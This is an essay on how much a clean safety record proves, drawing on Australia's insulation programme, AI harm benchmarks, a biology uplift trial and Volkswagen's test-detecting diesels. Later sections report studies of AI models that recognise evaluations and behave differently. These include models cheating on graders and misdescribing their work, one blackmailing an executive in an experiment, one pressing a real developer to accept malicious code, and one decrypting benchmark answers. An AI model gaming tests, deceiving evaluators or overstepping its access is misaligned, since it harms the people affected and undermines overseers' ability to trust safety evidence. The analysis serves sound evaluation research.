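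The department's daily checks on claims had a similar weakness. They flagged any company that claimed for more than 20 homes in a day and any individual who claimed for more than five. The checks could catch someone inventing jobs, but not an untrained installer who did four dangerous jobs a day.

In a forum post for the health and safety magazine *Safeguard*, Bateman summarises work by Ben Hutchinson, who found that safety audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that come before a disaster and served more as a source of comfort.

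The Australian desktop audits did find problems. When the programme closed in February 2010, the department had not acted on 328 recommendations to strike off installers, all based on desktop audits from the previous few months. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the main audit contractor, had complained about this a week earlier. These audits fit what Rae and Alexander call "neither blind nor safe", because they revealed problems and the department failed to respond.

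The department was also stricter about missing documents than about dangerous work. Until December 2009, it sent deregistration letters to installers who didn't submit the papers for a desktop audit. If a roof inspection found a fire risk, the department asked the installer to fix it but gave no deadline. By June 2010, 3,456 installers had lost or given up their registration. Of these, 2,827 had failed to respond to the programme's terms and conditions, and only 25 had lost their registration for breaking them.

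### What the inspectors found

The Australian National Audit Office reports the results of 13,808 roof inspections:

| Result | Roofs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully compliant | 9,756 | 70.7% |
| Quality problems, such as thin or unfinished insulation | 2,551 | 18.5% |
| Safety hazards | 1,351 | 9.8% |
| Possible fraud | 150 | 1.1% |

Inspectors found nine times as many roofs with safety hazards as with signs of fraud. These figures don't give the rates for the whole programme, because inspectors chose many of the addresses after a complaint or a bad result elsewhere. Even so, the audits were designed mainly to find fraud, the rarest of the three problems.

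The department needed only a small number of early inspections to decide whether to stop and redesign the programme. If 10% of roofs had hazards, 187 random inspections would find about 19 of them, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 100 million. This is true even if the 187 roofs are a tiny share of the total. Making each home safe would have required far more inspections, because inspecting 1% of roofs leaves about 99% of the dangerous ones undiscovered.

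Inspections also help only if someone reads the results. The department raised its target from 400 roofs a month in September to 1,000 a week in November and December. In January it cut the target to 400 a week so that staff could catch up on analysing earlier results. A result could take five or six weeks to arrive, and in that time an installer could work on many more homes.

Even a perfect roof inspection would have shown only part of the danger to installers, because it takes place after they have left. It can't show whether they turned off the electricity before starting or how hot the roof was while they worked. Padula explains that turning off the power reduces the risk of a shock but makes it harder to fit the insulation and get rid of the heat. Someone would have had to watch installers work to find out how they dealt with this trade-off.

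After the programme closed, the government had electricians check homes with foil insulation, and 17% of those homes had electrical faults that predated the foil. If that rate held generally, an installer working on ten homes would have an 84% chance of encountering at least one home with such a fault. An audit of the installer's certificates and insurance could not have revealed these faults.

### What the absence of deaths showed

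For the first eight months, nobody died, but like the shuttle's run of safe flights, this was weak evidence of safety. The government paid for about 1.23 million installations in total, and four installers died, which is about one death for every 308,000 installations. The early phase, from February to June 2009, covered about 73,000. At the same death rate:

expected deaths = 73,000 ÷ 308,000 ≈ 0.24

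The chance of no deaths in that phase was therefore about 79%, even if the work was as dangerous as it later proved to be.

A single company's record showed even less. The average company that made claims in the main phase did about 154 installations. At the programme's overall death rate, such a company would have a 99.95% chance of no deaths. A company ten times as dangerous would still have a 99.5% chance. The likelihood ratio of a clean record, comparing the average company with the dangerous one, is:

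0.9995 ÷ 0.9950 ≈ 1.005

A regulator who ranked companies by deaths would rank them almost entirely by luck. Counting minor injuries would give larger numbers, but the count would depend on people reporting them. A company with few recorded injuries may be careful, or it may not write injuries down.

Roof faults are common enough to distinguish careful companies from careless ones much sooner than deaths would. When the department had doubts about an installer, it sampled five of the installer's addresses or 5% of the claims, whichever was more. Suppose a careful company leaves a hazard in 2% of roofs and a careless one in 30%. If all five roofs are clean, the likelihood ratio is 0.98⁵ ÷ 0.70⁵, or about 5.4, which should raise someone's confidence that the company is careful from 80% to 96%. These hazard rates are illustrative, and a hazard left for the householder is not quite the same as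 a danger to the installer, but five visits would provide far more evidence than a year without a death.

### After the first death

Matthew Fuller, a 25-year-old installer, was the first to die. He was electrocuted in October 2009. Two of the four deaths involved metal staples and foil, the combination that Ruz had warned about. In briefings to the minister on October 19, 21 and 22, the department discussed the danger of electrocution from foil but recommended keeping it in the programme. The government banned foil in early February 2010, less than two weeks before it closed the whole programme.

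Rae and Alexander count these briefings as probatively blind. They argue that the department started with sources that made the danger clear and produced advice that understated it. This seems right about the advice on foil, but not about the department's whole response. The Australian National Audit Office found that the government and the department became less willing to accept safety risks after Fuller's death. On November 1, the minister announced electrical inspections for about 2,200 Queensland homes with foil, and inspectors completed 835 before a larger programme took over. Officials had evidently become more worried, but they responded by looking for dangerous foil in finished homes while installers went on fitting it elsewhere.

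The commission's questioning of a minister about another briefing shows how people can accept a description of safety controls in place of the controls themselves. A lawyer asked whether the minister should have found out how much risk would remain after the department's precautions. The minister said no, because the next sentence of the briefing described what the department proposed to do about it. The briefing showed that officials had a plan, which is much weaker evidence of safety than a sign that the plan was working.

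### What a record proves

The programme's work orders were poor evidence of the work they were supposed to prove. Householders signed a numbered form when the work was finished, and the installer entered the number to claim payment. In June 2009, the department told the minister that it would track these numbers against individual installers. According to the Australian National Audit Office, the department never checked whether installers were using numbers it had issued to them. It paid at least 1,032 claims with numbers that it appears never to have issued to anyone.

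On October 22, Medicare Australia, the agency that processed the payments, asked whether it could stop keeping the register of installers' numbers. The register took a lot of work, and people already knew that installers were using one another's numbers. The department agreed. This misuse was a good reason to start checking the numbers, but nobody could check them without the register.

The claims system checked that each work order number was new and had eight digits. It also required installers to enter the area they had insulated, but accepted zero. The government paid 14 claims with an area of zero, worth about $20,000.

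Asking householders was a better way to find out whether the work had been done. Medicare Australia wrote to every address in the claims, and 2,883 people had complained by March 2010 that they had received no insulation. Householders had no obvious reason to cover for an installer who had never turned up, so their answers were likely to differ between real and invented jobs. The letters would have been a poor test of safety, because few householders could tell from below whether a staple had gone through a cable. The Australian National Audit Office considered it unrealistic to expect them to check the quality of the work.

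Most of the programme's records did prove something. The trouble came when people relied on them for a larger claim.

| Record | What it proves | What people used it to support | A more direct check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction safety card | The worker completed a basic course | The worker can work safely in a roof | Watch the worker on a job |
| Supervisor's trade qualification | The supervisor has the qualification | Someone competent oversees the installers | Visit jobs without notice |
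| Work order number | Someone entered an unused eight-digit number | A householder signed for finished work | Ask the householder |
| Risk register | Officials listed these risks | Officials have found the important risks | Compare it with deaths in similar programmes |

A paperwork record can still be good evidence of safe work if the two usually occur together. If supervisors with trade qualifications run safer jobs, checking qualifications is an inexpensive way to find dangerous companies. The department had audited the papers of about 1,000 installers and inspected about 14,000 roofs, so it could have tested this by comparing hazard rates for installers who passed the desktop audit and those who failed. If both groups had left hazards equally often, a pass would have been no evidence of safe work (a likelihood ratio of 1). The department never used its audit results to work out which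 installers posed the greatest risk.

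## A clean safety benchmark: what zero harmful answers shows

Before releasing an AI model, developers commonly give it a fixed set of harmful requests, such as for instructions for making a weapon, and count the harmful answers. A count of zero can be strong evidence of safety or almost none, depending on how often an unsafe model would give harmful answers to these requests.

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model answers all of them without giving a single harmful answer.

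### The arithmetic of zero

If the model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of prompts like these, it has a 1 − p chance of answering any one of them harmlessly. For n independent prompts:

chance of a clean result = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts (0.999⁵²⁰), and the chance rises to 95% if the rate is one in 10,000.

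The same formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%

That is about one harmful answer in 174. If the true rate were higher, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in the test would have been more than 95%. The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of prompts, which here gives 0.58%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

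The actual harm rate could be far lower than the bound. But a developer that expects 100,000 requests of this kind a day could not use the clean result to rule out 570 harmful answers a day.

To find out how far a clean result should change someone's mind, Kaur compares a model that has some harm rate with one that has half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The likelihood ratio in favour of the safer model is:

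[(1 − p/2) ÷ (1 − p)]ⁿ

| Harm rate of the less safe model | Its chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Belief in the safer model (from 80%) | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold change in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 98% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1.3 | 84% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1.03 | 80% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 | 80% | 460,514 |

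The same clean result provides strong evidence in the top row and almost none in the bottom two. The number of prompts in the last column is roughly 4.6 divided by the harm rate, so a harm 100 times rarer requires about 100 times as many prompts.

Halving the harm rate is a fairly small difference to detect, but a clean result on 520 prompts is little better at distinguishing a model that is harmful once in 10,000 prompts from one that is never harmful. The first model would produce a clean result about 95% of the time and the second always would, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

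A tenfold change in the odds may also be too little. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Kaur calculates that the regulator needs a hundredfold change, which takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

Kaur acknowledges that this mathematics is elementary and traces the zero-count bound to a medical paper from 1983. The harm rates in the table are assumptions. Nobody has good figures for how often a given model would help with, say, a biological weapon, so we can't tell which row such a harm belongs in. Kaur concludes only that, if a harm is rare enough, no benchmark of practical size can provide much evidence that it is absent. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit. That may be too low for automated testing, but raising it to a million would only extend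 the range to harms ten times as rare.

Kaur also claims, in the other direction, that at a harm rate of 1 in 100 a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This is correct but slightly misleading, because at that rate both results favour the safer model. In 520 answers, the less safe model would give about five harmful ones on average and the safer model between two and three, so one is a low count for either. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a single harmful answer would nearly halve the odds that the model is the safer one, while a clean result would raise them by only 3%. A harmful answer also proves that the model can produce it, which no number of clean answers could rule out.

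Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting a bound for one. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. The eight public test suites that Kaur examined had between 250 and 2,100. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, similarly found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a dangerous ability had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. They propose checking the results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. Even with that saving, 520 prompts would be far too few for a test that needs 46,049.

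### Getting more from each prompt

One way around these numbers is to record more than whether each answer was "harmful" or "harmless". A model's output is partly random, so a prompt it refuses once might still get a harmful answer one time in 200. A single refusal doesn't distinguish that prompt from one the model would always refuse.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for each prompt by sampling many answers or by calculating from the model's word probabilities how likely it was to give a particular harmful answer. They then extrapolated from the ten highest values in the test set to estimate how high the values would go among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

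A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a count of zero harmful answers on 900 prompts would have given only an upper bound, not a forecast. The method was better here than the usual decision rule, which does not distinguish a prompt that never works from one that works occasionally. Its forecasts still depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest. In one set of forecasts for the most dangerous prompt in a large collection, it underestimated the risk about a third of the time. It also assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts.

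### Attack success rates

Red-teamers who adapt their prompts to the model's answers can learn much more from each attempt than they could from each prompt in a fixed benchmark. They often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced harmful output. Kaur compares two hypothetical methods with the same success rate against unsafe models.

| | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
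| Succeeds against unsafe models | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds against acceptable models | 10% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio if one attack fails | 9 | 1.5 |
| Belief that the model is acceptable (from 80%) | 97% | 86% |

Method A fails against 90% of acceptable models and 10% of unsafe ones, while method B fails against 15% of acceptable models and 10% of unsafe ones. Five independent failures of method B give a likelihood ratio of 7.6 in favor of the model being acceptable, which is less than the ratio of 9 from one failure of method A. A method could behave like B if, for example, its scoring rule counted harmless general information as a successful attack.

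Someone who knows only the 90% can't tell A from B. Measuring the other rate requires a model known to be acceptable, which Kaur thinks is harder to get than one known to be unsafe. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in an adaptive attack as a separate trial. A tester who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial.

Success rates from different studies may not measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of models or attacks are "apples-to-oranges". One study might score a single answer to each prompt, while another samples many and scores the one that looks most harmful. If each answer has a 5% chance of being harmful, the attack's success rate would be about 5% in the first study and, with 20 answers per prompt, about 64% in the second, even though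 the model is equally safe in both.

A failed attack also shows only what that attack could do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper limit. It cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

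This doesn't contradict the 0.57% bound, which limits how often the model gives harmful answers to prompts like the ones in the test, asked in the same way. Someone with a better method of eliciting harmful answers could succeed much more often with the same model.

### Related prompts

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. If it always responded to every version the same way, the extra versions would add no evidence.

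Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

effective number of prompts = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group of related ones, and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. With groups of 25, they provide as much as about 153, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to nearly 2%. Putting the effective number into the earlier formula gives only an approximation, but related prompts certainly make a clean result more likely for an unsafe model.

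Kaur found an example in the model card, or published test summary, for Anthropic's Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and the card reported that 4 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. In one of those four cases, about half the responses were bad, but the card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses. We can therefore estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts can produce a harmful response, but we can't tell what share of responses are harmful. That share matters more to users because responses are what they receive.

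### Test prompts and real use

Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery relied on data from industrial cells that may have worked under quite different conditions. A benchmark has the same weakness if its prompts differ from what users will ask. A clean result on one kind of prompt gives no upper limit on the harm rate for another, unless there is reason to think the model treats them alike.

Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By one measure, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar in wording to one another as to the real requests. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers send, as they are meant to, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

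OpenAI researchers tested a more realistic method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write its own. They then used the rate of bad behaviour in these answers to predict the rate after release. For comparison, they used a set of difficult prompts that had caused bad behaviour in the past.

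When the rate of a kind of disallowed content later changed by at least half, replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. Testing with difficult prompts predicted this correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. Those prompts were also real, but testers had picked them because they caused failures, so the results were a poor guide to ordinary use. The prompts may still help find a model's weak points.

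For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was a difference between the simulation's software and the real product's. So a test that uses real prompts can still give misleading results if something else about it is unrealistic.

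Replaying conversations can also miss rare harms. The researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, which is the rate the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean conversations. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

Realistic prompts have another advantage, which is that a model is less likely to recognise them as a test and behave differently.

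### A trial with human novices

Benchmarks measure a model's answers, but the danger often depends on what people can do with them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials, and the people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

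The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI users succeeding anywhere from about a quarter as often as the internet group to 2.6 times as often. In percentage points, the difference could be anything from 9.9 in favour of the internet group to 6.9 in favour of the AI group.

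The researchers had planned for a much clearer answer. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting a benefit that large. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, a finding of "no significant benefit" would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, in favour of AI being no help, which is as strong as a pass on the strict test at the start.

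But the tasks were so hard that few people in either group finished them. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

| True effect of AI | Chance that the trial would miss it | Likelihood ratio of "no significant benefit" | Likelihood ratio of the actual counts |
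| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles the odds of success | 64% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Triples the odds of success | 27% | 3.5 | 6 |

The ratios compare each effect with no effect. The actual counts are somewhat better evidence than the verdict because the AI group did slightly worse than the other group, which would be unusual if AI helped a lot. Even so, someone who was 80% confident that AI was no help, and thought the alternative was a doubling of the odds, should end up only about 90% confident.

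The trial was much better evidence on whether novices with AI would often succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results, and the median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 participants would have been about one in a million.

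After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028, 30 left it unchanged, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems reasonable, since the trial ruled out a high success rate but not a considerable benefit from AI.

The more detailed records contain some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less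 weight than the measure they chose in advance. But recording each step preserved information that a single pass-or-fail result would have lost.

The trial also differed from real misuse. It made success easier by giving participants a fully equipped laboratory and splitting the work into separate tasks. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine, and a determined person might learn to use the models better. In a commentary published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), someone who worked on the trial warns that such studies may underestimate what models can do in the real world.

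The choice of task also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI gave novices large benefits on biology problems they could solve at a computer. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The computer-based study and the laboratory trial can both be right, because knowing the correct procedure is different from carrying it out by hand. Neither result supports a claim about the other kind of work, and the laboratory trial provides little evidence about models released since mid-2025.

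A bigger trial could settle more, but it would need nearly 900 people, about six times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from 6.6%. The original trial cost $1.9 million, and METR reports that developers launched four new leading models while it was running. It would be cheaper to choose in advance an outcome that more people reach, such as completing a particular step. Researchers could then detect a smaller benefit with the same number of people, but they would still have to show that reaching that step makes a dangerous result more likely.

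## Systems that recognise the test: Volkswagen diesels and frontier AI models

Estimating risk from a clean benchmark result assumes that the system behaves in the test as it would anywhere else. That assumption failed for the diesel cars Volkswagen sold in the United States between 2009 and 2015, which had software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. The cars passed in the laboratory, but their emissions on the road were many times the legal limit.

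### The laboratory cycle and the road

US regulators test a car's emissions on rollers, with a driver following a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars but also makes the test easy to recognise. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, Volkswagen's software tracked the car's steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When the readings matched the test, the car ran its pollution controls in full. Otherwise it switched to a setting that weakened them, and its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

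Researchers at West Virginia University published the first strong evidence of this in 2014. They fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had met the limit in a laboratory.

The third car, a BMW X5, stayed at or below the limit on most of the routes, which showed that a diesel car could pass this test. Hills and traffic can make any car pollute more than it does on rollers, so if all three cars had exceeded the limit, the roads or the equipment might have been the cause.

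Repeating the standard laboratory test would not have exposed the Volkswagens, because their software would have recognised the test every time. A car with this software was about as likely to pass as a clean car (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The test could still catch dirty cars without such software, but its success with those cars did not show that it would catch the Volkswagens.

Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board tested updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. It then also found high emissions in the laboratory by repeating one phase of the standard test cycle, which made emissions climb as the test went on. A laboratory test could therefore reveal the problem as long as the car's software didn't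 recognise the test. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to detect emissions tests, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that recognised emissions tests, so investigators could examine the code and question the people responsible. An AI model's behaviour comes from training, and a model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

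### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it. Evaluators can look for it by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

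The 96% figure alone doesn't show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell a test from real use, because that also depends on how often it has the same suspicion during real work. If it considered the possibility in 90% of real tasks too, its suspicion would be only about 1.07 times as likely in a test as in real use (0.96/0.90). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they are able to. A model might be good at this when asked but seldom bring it up.

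Written reasoning can also fail to show that a model has recognised a test. AISI measured how much models can work out without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model managed problems that would take the student about six. Noticing that a company in a test scenario seems made up probably takes much less thought.

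Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the system card for Mythos 5.2, the report on tests and risks that Anthropic published with the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

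The 43% and 96% figures measure different things, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. A model that became more careful when it noticed a test and one that became more reckless could both get a high score, so readers of the card can't tell whether to trust the good results less or the bad ones.

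Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that this could make behavioural tests weaker evidence of alignment, and that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect. It is making its tests more realistic, but also intends to keep other lines of argument that don't depend on those tests. It also worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

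### When recognition changes behaviour

Test results can still be useful when a model recognises every test, as long as recognising them doesn't change its behaviour. Safe systems pass the strict test described at the start 95% of the time, and unsafe ones pass it 10% of the time. Suppose that knowing it is a test doesn't affect safe models, and that three unsafe models each react to knowing it in a different way.

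| How often the unsafe model recognises the test | How often it passes when it does | How often it passes overall | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief in safety after a pass (from 80%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | 10% (no change) | 10% | 9.5 | 97% |
| 20% | 90% | 26% | 3.7 | 94% |
| 96% | 90% | 87% | 1.1 | 81% |

The models in the first and last rows recognise the test equally often, but the test is nearly useless only for the last one. The middle row shows that a model that seldom recognises the test can weaken the evidence more than one that almost always does. Knowing how often a model recognises the test isn't enough to determine which row describes it.

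To find out, someone has to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping everything else the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice tried this on Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards. The task was a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to misbehave, in this case by cheating. In some runs, peralice added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

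| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A drop that large can turn an informative test into a weak one. Suppose an evaluator runs the task ten times independently and the model never cheats. A model that cheats 34% of the time would have a 1.6% chance of producing this result (0.66¹⁰), so the likelihood ratio is 64 in favour of a model that never cheats. If the line has cut the cheating rate to 7%, the same result has a 48% chance and the ratio is about 2.

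The experiment is tentative, as peralice stresses. It took a couple of days and, because such tests are expensive, used only the most revealing of the prompt changes from an earlier post, which was more likely to produce a large effect than a typical change. The line was also unlike anything the model would normally see, and Fable 5.2 may have taken it as a hint to follow the rules. After a comment from another researcher, peralice was no longer sure that the post's original title, "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", was true, and withdrew it.

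The rest of the post gives a different reason for caution about good scores. In most of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated. Overall, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. It seemed so honest that when the automatic graders reported cheating, peralice first assumed they had a bug. peralice then looked more closely and found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary coding task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap. peralice tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

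Researchers can also change a model's beliefs by altering its internal states. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a Russian news report, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in July 2026. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is hiding an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, but internal patterns that stand for "fake" and "fictional" became active before it answered. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

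So the original clean result came partly from the model treating the scene as staged. The experiment doesn't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail people in real use, because suppressing a pattern may disturb the model in other ways. Suppressing unrelated patterns would be a useful comparison, since the result would mean much less if that also led to blackmail.

Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* found a similar tendency using traps in four real codebases. The researchers gave models conflicting goals, some as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils, and tested whether they would secretly act on them. Models usually did so less when they were aware of the test, but some still did after recognising the trap. Such a failure is particularly strong evidence against a model, because it misbehaved despite having a reason not to.

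### Models that behave worse in tests

In all of these experiments, models behaved better when they suspected a test, as most people would expect. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) reports the opposite for models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is testing or monitoring them. These models respected warnings more often in production (real use) than in comparable tests, so the tests made their behaviour look worse than it was.

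OpenAI's experiments suggest that how a model behaves when it recognises a test depends partly on the purpose it infers for the test, which would help explain the conflicting results. A scenario where an assistant discovers an executive's affair looks like a test of ethics, so a model that recognises it may behave well. A coding task with a warning in the way might look like a test of whether the model can finish the job, so a model that interprets it that way may ignore the warning.

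In a more serious example, a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it created fake accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub and pressed a real developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused.

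iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes how the model considered whether its surroundings were real. It judged that GitHub probably was, but apparently concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Belief in the test may therefore have made the attack more likely. In four earlier incidents, Anthropic reports, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had in fact connected it to the open internet. Neither case proves that Claude would have behaved better had it known the truth, since nobody reran the same situation with that one belief changed.

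Recognising a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. The BrowseComp benchmark measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way is weak evidence of the model's ability to search.

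OpenAI also found that models which did better in its tests tended to do better in production. Test scores can therefore rank models correctly even when they don't match the rates in production. Suppose one model respects warnings in 60% of tests and 80% of real tasks, and another in 80% of tests and 90% of real tasks. The scores rank the two models correctly but are too low for both. They are good enough for choosing between the models, but not for deciding whether either is safe to release.

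The correlation is also weaker evidence about a model that is trying to deceive its testers. It comes from the models OpenAI has studied, and if they mostly behave in real use as they do in tests, test scores will predict production behaviour well. A deceptive model would be an exception to that pattern. A similar comparison of ordinary diesel cars might have found that those with cleaner laboratory results were also cleaner on the road, without revealing anything about Volkswagen's software.

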